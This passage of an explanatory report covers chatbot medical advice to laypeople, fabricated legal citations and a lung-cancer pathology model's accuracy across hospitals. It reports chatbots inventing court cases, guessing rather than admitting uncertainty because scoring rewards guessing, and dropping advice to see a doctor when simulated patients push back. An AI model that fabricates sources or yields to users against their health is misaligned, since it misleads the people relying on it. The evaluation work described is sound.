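Users also had less to gain from the models when choosing what action to take, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even a user who followed their advice perfectly would often have chosen wrongly. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, similarly reports average accuracy on this kind of decision ranging from 47% to 62% for laypeople and from 58% to 70% for language models.

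### Where the right answer was lost

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The models averaged about 69% in these conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the full case. The drop was larger between the conversations and the users' final answers, less than 35% of which named a relevant condition. Of the users whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half went on to name one.

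Much of the first drop came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes how a model suggested indigestion to a participant with the gallstones scenario, who had reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came.

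People without medical training don't know which symptoms matter, so it is hard for them to avoid leaving out important ones. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One participant appears to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first answered correctly, then added wrong answers as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single phrase that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

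The second drop occurred because users chose poorly among the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than they would have done by picking suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average, although the differences between the models were small.

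Laypeople may be unable to tell which medical answers are good. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Ten laypeople rated all three chatbots favorably and saw little difference between them.

### One headache, two answers

GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants who had the subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario. The Star printed both exchanges. The first participant reported "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eye pain from light. GPT-4o suggested that this was a migraine or tension headache. It recommended a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers, and a visit to a health professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

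The second participant wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and trouble concentrating, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage and told the participant to go to the emergency room.

The first message left out the most important clue, that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would also take the second message more seriously, so the model's reaction to the word "suddenly" was not in itself a fault. But a doctor who received the first message would ask when and how the headache began, and GPT-4o didn't. The symptoms in the first message were also already cause for concern, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis even if it develops slowly.

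The first participant had little reason to question the reply. Migraine is a familiar explanation that fits the symptoms, and the advice to seek help if they got worse sounds cautious, but waiting could be fatal with a real hemorrhage.

Two exchanges aren't enough to show that the wording caused the difference, because a language model can also give different replies to the same message. Sending each message to GPT-4o many times would show which explanation is right. Either one would make the advice unreliable for the patient.

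### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions from the MedQA benchmark, all about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. But the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly while its users were right less than 20% of the time. Some of these scores are imprecise because they are based on few questions (only six concerned tinnitus, for example), but gaps of 60 points are too large and too frequent for this to explain them.

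Exam questions don't test the part of the task that went wrong in the trial. The question writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in medical language, and nobody has to interpret the answer. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that taking the history is enough for 75–80% of diagnoses. A test that supplies the history is a poor measure of how well a chatbot can help a patient.

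Simulated patients are an inexpensive way to add conversation to tests that lack it. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use plain language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the best action 57.3% of the time.

The simulation mostly failed to identify the scenarios that people find difficult, which could have made it useful despite being overly optimistic. When simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 3 points better at choosing an action and no better at naming a condition. The relationship is weak partly because the simulated patients' choices of action exaggerated the differences between scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model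 and scenario, they were right in all ten attempts or in none. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are imprecise, but none of the six estimates is compatible with simulated and real scores rising and falling one for one.

This is probably because a single model played every patient. It read the whole scenario carefully each time and described the symptoms in much the same way, whereas real people differ in what they notice, forget and misunderstand.

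A Chinese trial found a similar bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested short training videos on how to talk to a medical chatbot. The training raised patients' awareness of their health needs by 1.25 points on a five-point scale in simulations, but by 0.61 points among real people. The researchers had planned for 1,200 participants based on the simulations and had to raise this to 2,000 partway through the trial.

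Simulations can still reveal that a fault exists, especially if the simulated patient is difficult. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports a 2026 British test of five chatbots with fictional patients who had signs of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. When the patient accepted the advice to see a doctor, the chatbots stuck to it in all 350 conversations. When the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests, they stuck to it in only 225 of 350 (64%). A test with only cooperative patients would have missed this fault. How often chatbots drop the advice in practice depends on how often real patients argue, which the simulation can't measure.

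### Newer models

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not hold for current ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted, that the company had retired the version tested and that current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. GPT-4o's failure to ask one was part of the problem in the headache case.

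Tests without human users show mixed progress since then. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations based on health records, GPT-5.5 scored 3.55 for diagnosis and GPT-4o scored 2.69. But *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in newer models' advice on where to seek care. The best model was right 74% of the time. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test on 60 written cases in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

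These tests can't show whether the Oxford result still holds. More medical knowledge alone probably wouldn't have changed it much, at least for naming conditions, because the models already succeeded about 95% of the time when they had all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to get more information from users and make its best suggestion easier to recognize. It is plausible that newer models do this, but showing it would require another trial with people.

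### The same model in other trials

The model's age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o clearly helped people in two other randomized trials. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested 68 German medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي* reports a trial of 2,400 Chinese adults without medical training, half of whom used LungDiag, which combines GPT-4o with specialized knowledge of respiratory disease.

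| | Oxford | LungDiag | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Ten everyday scenarios | Hypothetical respiratory cases | Three rheumatology cases |
| Correct diagnosis with ordinary sources | 40–48% | 54.5% | 32.4% |
| Correct diagnosis with the model | under 34.5% | 81.2% | 77.5% |

The diagnosis scores are not directly comparable, because each trial had its own cases and scoring. The contrast within each trial is more informative.

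The student trial removed most of the first problem because students had to paste in a standard prompt and the complete case, and supervisors made them try again if anything was missing. The model then listed five possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each. The students were also better at using the reply. GPT-4o's first suggestion was correct in 73 cases, and students replaced it with a wrong answer in only eight of these. The students did slightly better than the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time.

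Medical training did not fully protect the students from the model's mistakes, though. In a case about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, 73.5% of the students made the correct diagnosis before they consulted GPT-4o. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and the share of correct diagnoses fell to 52.9%. Two students kept the correct diagnosis after asking the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease, which few members of the public would think to ask about. After the students used the model, their confidence also no longer predicted whether they were right.

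This case suggests that a model helps most when users know little about the condition and the model knows a lot. In another case, about a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students who used GPT-4o found the diagnosis, while none of the control group did. The Oxford scenarios were mostly about common conditions, for which a search engine or common sense may already work fairly well.

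LungDiag is stronger evidence that chatbots can help the public, because its users were laypeople. However, the tool covered only one branch of medicine, and participants used it to complete a questionnaire, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. If they could enter the questions roughly as written, they had less chance to leave out something important. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from this and how much from the tool's specialized knowledge. The gain was also much smaller for deciding what care a patient needed, with 53.4% correct compared with 47.1% for ordinary search.

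*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, has a design closer to Oxford's. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compares people using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with people using a search engine and with DeepSeek alone, so it can measure the same gap for a different model.

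### People with their own symptoms

The Oxford participants were also acting out written scenarios. Somebody who is really ill can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to be careful than a volunteer paid £2.25. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have no written summary of the relevant facts. The control group was acting too, so the acting doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse.

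Breda and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version left the user to guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user. An answer counted as accurate if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the user reported from a health professional. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. The two that followed standard medical questions were accurate 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that let the model choose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

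A chatbot can therefore recover much of what users leave out if its developers instruct it to ask. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high because only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis, and some may have received it before the conversation, which could have affected how they described their symptoms. More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. This matters because more than half of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred after the model replied.

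The Chinese trial tested videos that train people to use a chatbot. Li and colleagues developed the chatbot, P&P Care, with 36 patients, caregivers and health workers, some of whom said they did not know how to begin a conversation or what information to give. The trial included 2,113 people in 11 provinces, who discussed their own recent or current health problems. Trained participants had longer conversations, and graders who didn't know who had been trained rated them as more aware of their health needs (2.95 compared with 2.34 out of 5). The two groups rated their own awareness almost equally, at 3.79 and 3.72, which suggests that people judge their own understanding poorly.

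Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial is evidence that training helps people use one, but not that using one is better than going without. P&P Care scored higher than ordinary consultations for diagnosis, but the researchers did not randomize that comparison. They also graded only what people said, which puts clinicians at a disadvantage because they physically examined the patient in 39% of the ordinary consultations.

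Another option is to give the chatbot's output to a doctor instead of relying on the patient to interpret it. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviewed 98 patients before urgent primary care appointments at a Boston hospital and wrote a summary for the clinician. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they flagged one hallucination and clarified medical points in five cases. As Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out, the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the summaries improved the doctors' decisions.

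## Invented and misused citations in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have cited invented court cases in dozens of countries, even though anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case exists. Many have also cited real cases for things those cases don't say. An invented case is much easier to detect than a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, which a patient may have no way to recognize.

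Courts in the United States and many other countries follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer cites decisions that support each step of an argument. A citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the first page. Because citations follow a few fixed patterns, a language model can easily write a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent example was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, summarizes it in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of court decisions about such errors. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood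 by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for refusing to correct the record as well as for the original error.

Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, then added the full text of the fake opinion, including links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, and both now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations.

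### Counting the cases

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts Charlotin's total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. Five weeks earlier, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) had reported 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Most of the filers were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 entries worldwide involve lawyers. A senior English prosecutor recently cited an invented case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, so people can make this mistake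 without using a chatbot.

These figures count decisions, not filings or punishments. Charlotin generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material and gave this more than a passing mention. In some of the decisions, the court only gave a warning. The database misses fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a court noticed but didn't discuss. Counts of the known American cases also vary. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058, while Lexis had attached its warning to 889 decisions and Westlaw had attached its own to 797, according to UNC Law Library.

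The counts also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara, California, compared with almost none in 2022. But one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

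Case counts alone can mislead readers about who makes these mistakes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found that 90% of the law firms involved in 114 American cases had 25 lawyers or fewer. But small firms make up much of the profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers err more often than others. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases where the tool was identified, which may only reflect how many people use it.

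The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The latest figures will probably rise, because decisions take time to reach the database. The first three quarters already total 1,273, more than Demir found for the whole year in mid-October. Still, the 19% drop from the first quarter to the third is substantial, and Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better models and tools.

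AI use in court probably grew over the same months. If so, the risk per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the count. Alternatively, judges may have written about fake citations less often as such citations became routine, which would lower the count even if the filings had not improved.

### How retrieval fails

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent invented cases with retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of real cases and statutes, then adds the passages it finds to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. The model is less likely to invent a case when the prompt contains real ones, but its answer can still be wrong.

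The search may return the wrong document, because search software typically looks for text on the same topic as the question, and two rules on one topic can apply to different people. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of somebody who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A tool that finds only the first rule will confirm the 30 days and cite a real source that looks relevant. A user who reads this on day 40 may give up an appeal they can still file.

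The search may also return a case that a later court has overruled. The text of the old decision stays the same, so the passage doesn't show the model that the case no longer applies. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. The established citators require a paid subscription.

Finally, the system may find the right case and misstate it. For example, a judge may summarize one side's argument before rejecting it, and the model may present the summary as the court's ruling. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that didn't support the claim. People wrote these filings with various tools, so the number is weak evidence about retrieval in particular, but it shows that checking only whether a case exists would miss many errors.

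In their preregistered study *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Demir cites their finding that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. An earlier study found rates of at least 58% in general-purpose models, but it used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much retrieval helped the commercial tools. The companies have since changed the products tested in both studies.

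More recent evidence suggests the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models wrote briefs and in some cases could search real case law. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Lawyers using specialist tools have also got into trouble. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 American entries that name a product sold to lawyers. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most of the main vendors had made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

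### Eight generations of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each once the default for free users. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. They didn't count real cases that failed to support the claim, so the results are a lower bound on faulty citations.

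The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

These rates are per citation, and documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, 13% of such documents would contain at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate, and 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. In practice, errors probably cluster in documents on difficult subjects, so fewer documents would be affected, but a lawyer would still have to check every document.

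The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rate, so the obscurity of the cited cases can't fully explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. The newer models also wrote more citations per document, which makes each document more work to check even if the error rate stays the same.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem will not correct itself as models improve now looks too pessimistic, at least for invented cases. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a later analysis of 20 models in which the newest almost never made up a source. That analysis covered academic references, and the results may differ for legal ones, but it fits well with the fall in court cases during 2026. People keep using older models, so improvements take a while to show up in court.

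### Checking citations automatically

Software can check citations before a filing reaches the court. Liu and colleagues built a test for this from 1,000 excerpts of real appellate briefs filed before 2022, so that AI was unlikely to have written them. They inserted errors into half of the excerpts and added 300 case descriptions written by language models. The main checker was an agent that could search the web and legal databases. It kept a list of the citations with its current assessment of each, and had up to 30 steps to finish an excerpt.

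With GPT-5 as its model, the agent found 84.4% of the errors. The results by type were:

| Type of error | Share found by GPT-5 | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | over 80% | A complete list of cases |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | over 80% | A complete list of cases |
| A quotation has altered words | 95.2% | The text of the case |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | The text and a careful reading |
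| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | The text with its original page numbers |

Page numbers were difficult partly because many are available only in Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Only 40.8% of GPT-5's flags pointed to a real error. For Claude Code, a coding agent that the researchers ran with Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 76.1%, but the agent found only 62.8% of the errors. Errors are presumably rarer in real briefs than in the test, so an even larger share of flags would be false there.

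Some false alarms came from gaps in the free data. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, apparently treating a missing record as proof that the case was fake. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25.0%.

Better access to documents would not prevent every citation error, because models can miss a wrong citation even when they have the text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page or case and asked whether it supported the claim. When he swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the mismatch 93% to 100% of the time. But they tended to accept any page on the right topic. When he changed only the page number, so that the model received a different page of the right case, they detected the error 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions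 and 52% to 83% in briefs.

A wrong page number is often harmless, and some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time. The test is therefore a better measure of how closely models read than of how many damaging errors they would miss.

Suppose a lawyer uses one of these models to check a brief with 100 citations, five of which point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about four of the five errors and also flag about 14 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about three and flag about five correct ones. Either would save time compared with rereading all 100 citations, if the lawyer accepts missing one or two errors.

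### Why models guess

A research tool that finds no supporting case should report that it found none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason models often answer anyway. According to Demir's summary, models make mistakes in judging which statements are valid, and these mistakes persist because training and evaluation reward guessing.

The incentive follows from how most tests are scored. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better however unlikely the answer is to be right. If the test instead deducts c points for each wrong answer, a guess earns

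p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a deduction of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With a deduction of four points, the threshold is 80%.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one guesses at random among five options and gets six right, while the other abstains.

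| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no deduction | Score with one point deducted per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

A lawyer would much prefer the second model, even though the first looks better on an ordinary leaderboard. An invented case can lead to a fine, while an unanswered question only takes time to look up.

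The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in real models comes from this incentive and how much from other causes, such as a model's inability to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. A model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 95% will answer under almost any scoring rule. Changing the rule helps only if the model's confidence is reasonably calibrated and, above all, tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

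### When no option is right

Demir tested whether models abstain when the right authority is missing. He used the 5,314 test items from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five one-line descriptions states what that case decided. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 items by replacing the true description with a similar one from another case.

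Six ordinary language models chose a wrong description in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, an older model) of these items. When the correct description was present, each model wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time. The models therefore leaned strongly toward giving an answer, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Developers train at least some of them to make those probabilities match actual outcomes. One of the four, Jev, picked a wrong description least often, in 30% of the items, but it also rejected the correct description 26% of the time. The other three picked a wrong description in 41% to 61% of the items, which overlaps with the range for the ordinary models. If rewards for guessing were the main problem, one might expect decision models to do much better.

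Jev's error rate is low largely because it readily answers "none". It is fairer to compare models at the same rate of unnecessary abstention. Gemini wrongly abstained on 4.2% of the items that had a correct answer, and it identified 62.2% of the items that had none. At the same rate of wrong abstention, the best decision model identified 57.7%. Gemini, an ordinary language model, was therefore slightly better at telling the two kinds of item apart, even though its training may have rewarded guessing.

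The most direct evidence on training comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper, in which Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two ways. The version trained to imitate Jev's probabilities wrongly abstained 24.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the version trained on the correct answers. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference in training clearly affected how readily they abstained. That supports part of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, but it doesn't show that scoring rules made commercial models guess in the first place. Before this training, Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem, wrongly choosing "none" 58.1% of the time.

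Tests outside law also show that leading models differ greatly in how much they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

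Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in current models. The spread fits the incentive argument, since companies may reward caution to different degrees, but the models differ in too many other ways for the spread to test that argument. The rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all questions. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers, the same as a model that gets 40 right and guesses on 20% of the rest.

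A second model can reduce wrong citations without retraining the first. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option, and sent the other items to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews, in which the correct description had been present, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is only as bad as an unnecessary review, the two arrangements are about equally good, with 21.4 errors per 100 items for Gemini alone and 22.1 with the second model. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the weighted totals are 95 and 60, and using the second model is clearly better. In the remaining 9.4% of items, both models chose the same wrong option, and shared errors of this kind limit any check of one model by another.

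### Sanctions and their effect

Courts have mostly responded by punishing the people who sign the filings. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American entries that involve lawyers and record a sum of money. The largest sum was about $110,000. The sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The judges wrote that a lighter penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologized when they corrected their filing.

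Several courts have taken lawyers' candor into account. This gives lawyers a reason to admit to a fake citation, which the lawyers in Mata failed to do, but it only helps after the citation has reached the court.

Some lawyers have filed false quotations even after a warning. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

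Courts and regulators are also changing their rules. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Texas has proposed something similar, and California's bar has proposed an explicit duty for lawyers to check. Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, so these rules add little to their obligations, but the rules may make the duty to check harder to overlook.

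Sanctions alone have probably not worked. Castel's ruling in Mata attracted worldwide attention in 2023, yet Vaquill lists 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. More lawyers were using AI each year, so the numbers might have been higher without the fines. The recent decline in cases coincided with tougher penalties, but also with better models.

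Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves can help separate these explanations. Better models help both groups, but only lawyers face suspension and professional discipline, so their share of cases should fall if fear of punishment is driving the decline. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people representing themselves, so lawyers accounted for 42%. A year later, in Vaquill's count, they accounted for 40%. The comparison is crude, because AI use may have grown at different speeds in the two groups, but it gives little sign of an effect specific to lawyers.

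Punishment is an especially poor remedy for people without a lawyer. Many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they rarely have access to Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free public database covers the courts of every jurisdiction and one tribunal remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search". Americans can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, which matches it against more than 18 million others. If nothing comes up, the case may be fake or just missing from the database. Even if the case does come up, somebody still has to read it.

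## A pathology model moved between hospitals

Pathologists usually can't tell which mutations a lung tumor carries by looking at it under a microscope, so checking a model that predicts them requires a genetic test. The model's predictions also depend on how a laboratory prepared and scanned the tissue. Laboratories do this differently, so distribution shift is a constant problem for such models. EAGLE, a model that predicts a mutation in lung cancer, kept most of its accuracy when researchers tried it at other hospitals, but it did much worse for some groups of patients.

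### From a slide to a prediction

To make a slide, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue and stains it with hematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that turn it purple and pink. A scanner then produces an image too large for a model to process at once, so software divides it into square patches. EAGLE's patches are 224 pixels wide, or about 0.11 mm of tissue.

A pathology foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers called features (1,536 in EAGLE). Developers train it on a large collection of slides without using the diagnoses, and it learns to give similar features to patches that look alike.

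To predict something specific, developers then train a much smaller model on slides for which they know the answer. In EAGLE, this smaller model gives each patch a weight and combines the patches into one list of features for the whole slide. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the tumor has the mutation. Developers often leave the foundation model unchanged at this stage, but EAGLE's developers trained all the parts together, starting from the public foundation model Prov-GigaPath.

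### EAGLE at home and elsewhere

Some lung tumors have mutations in the EGFR gene, and patients with these tumors benefit from drugs that target the mutation. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York also runs a rapid test, which takes about two days but misses some mutations and uses up tissue. According to Mount Sinai's *Study Shows How AI Could Help Pathologists Match Cancer Patients*, rapid tests leave about one in four patients without enough tissue for sequencing.

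In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained EAGLE on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering to replace some of these rapid tests. They measured its accuracy by the AUC (also called AUROC), which shows how well the scores separate slides with the mutation from slides without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

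| Source of the slides | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering (not used in training) | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 294, 241 and 259 | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

The paper's overall AUC of 0.870 for the outside slides counts most of the Mount Sinai slides two or three times, once for each scanner, so they make up more than half of the 1,484 images. This makes the AUC less reliable as a sign that EAGLE performed as well on outside slides as it did at its original hospital.

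The overall AUC at Memorial Sloan Kettering also covers many metastases, on which EAGLE scored 0.75, compared with 0.90 on tumors in the lung. The Cancer Genome Atlas slides come only from primary tumors, so the fair comparison is between 0.90 and the 0.86 on those slides. Some of that drop may be due to poor slides, since the AUC rose to 0.918 when the researchers removed those with the most severe defects. The drop in Gothenburg looks larger, but 95 slides are too few to measure it well.

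Larger independent tests suggest a moderate loss in performance. In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.83 among 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 among 339 patients in a European trial.

At Dana-Farber, the model performed below its average on two groups. Its AUC was 0.66 for samples from the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and 0.68 for Asian patients. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.78, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. EGFR mutations were far more common in Asian patients (63%, compared with 25% overall), but the gap remained when the researchers matched the mutation rates of Asian and European patients.

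The cause could be a difference in how the tumors look or in the slides EAGLE learned from. DeepGEM, a rival model trained on Chinese patients, did even worse on Dana-Farber's Asian patients, with an AUC of 0.52. Training on patients of similar ancestry was evidently not enough to make that model work at a different hospital.

### The silent trial

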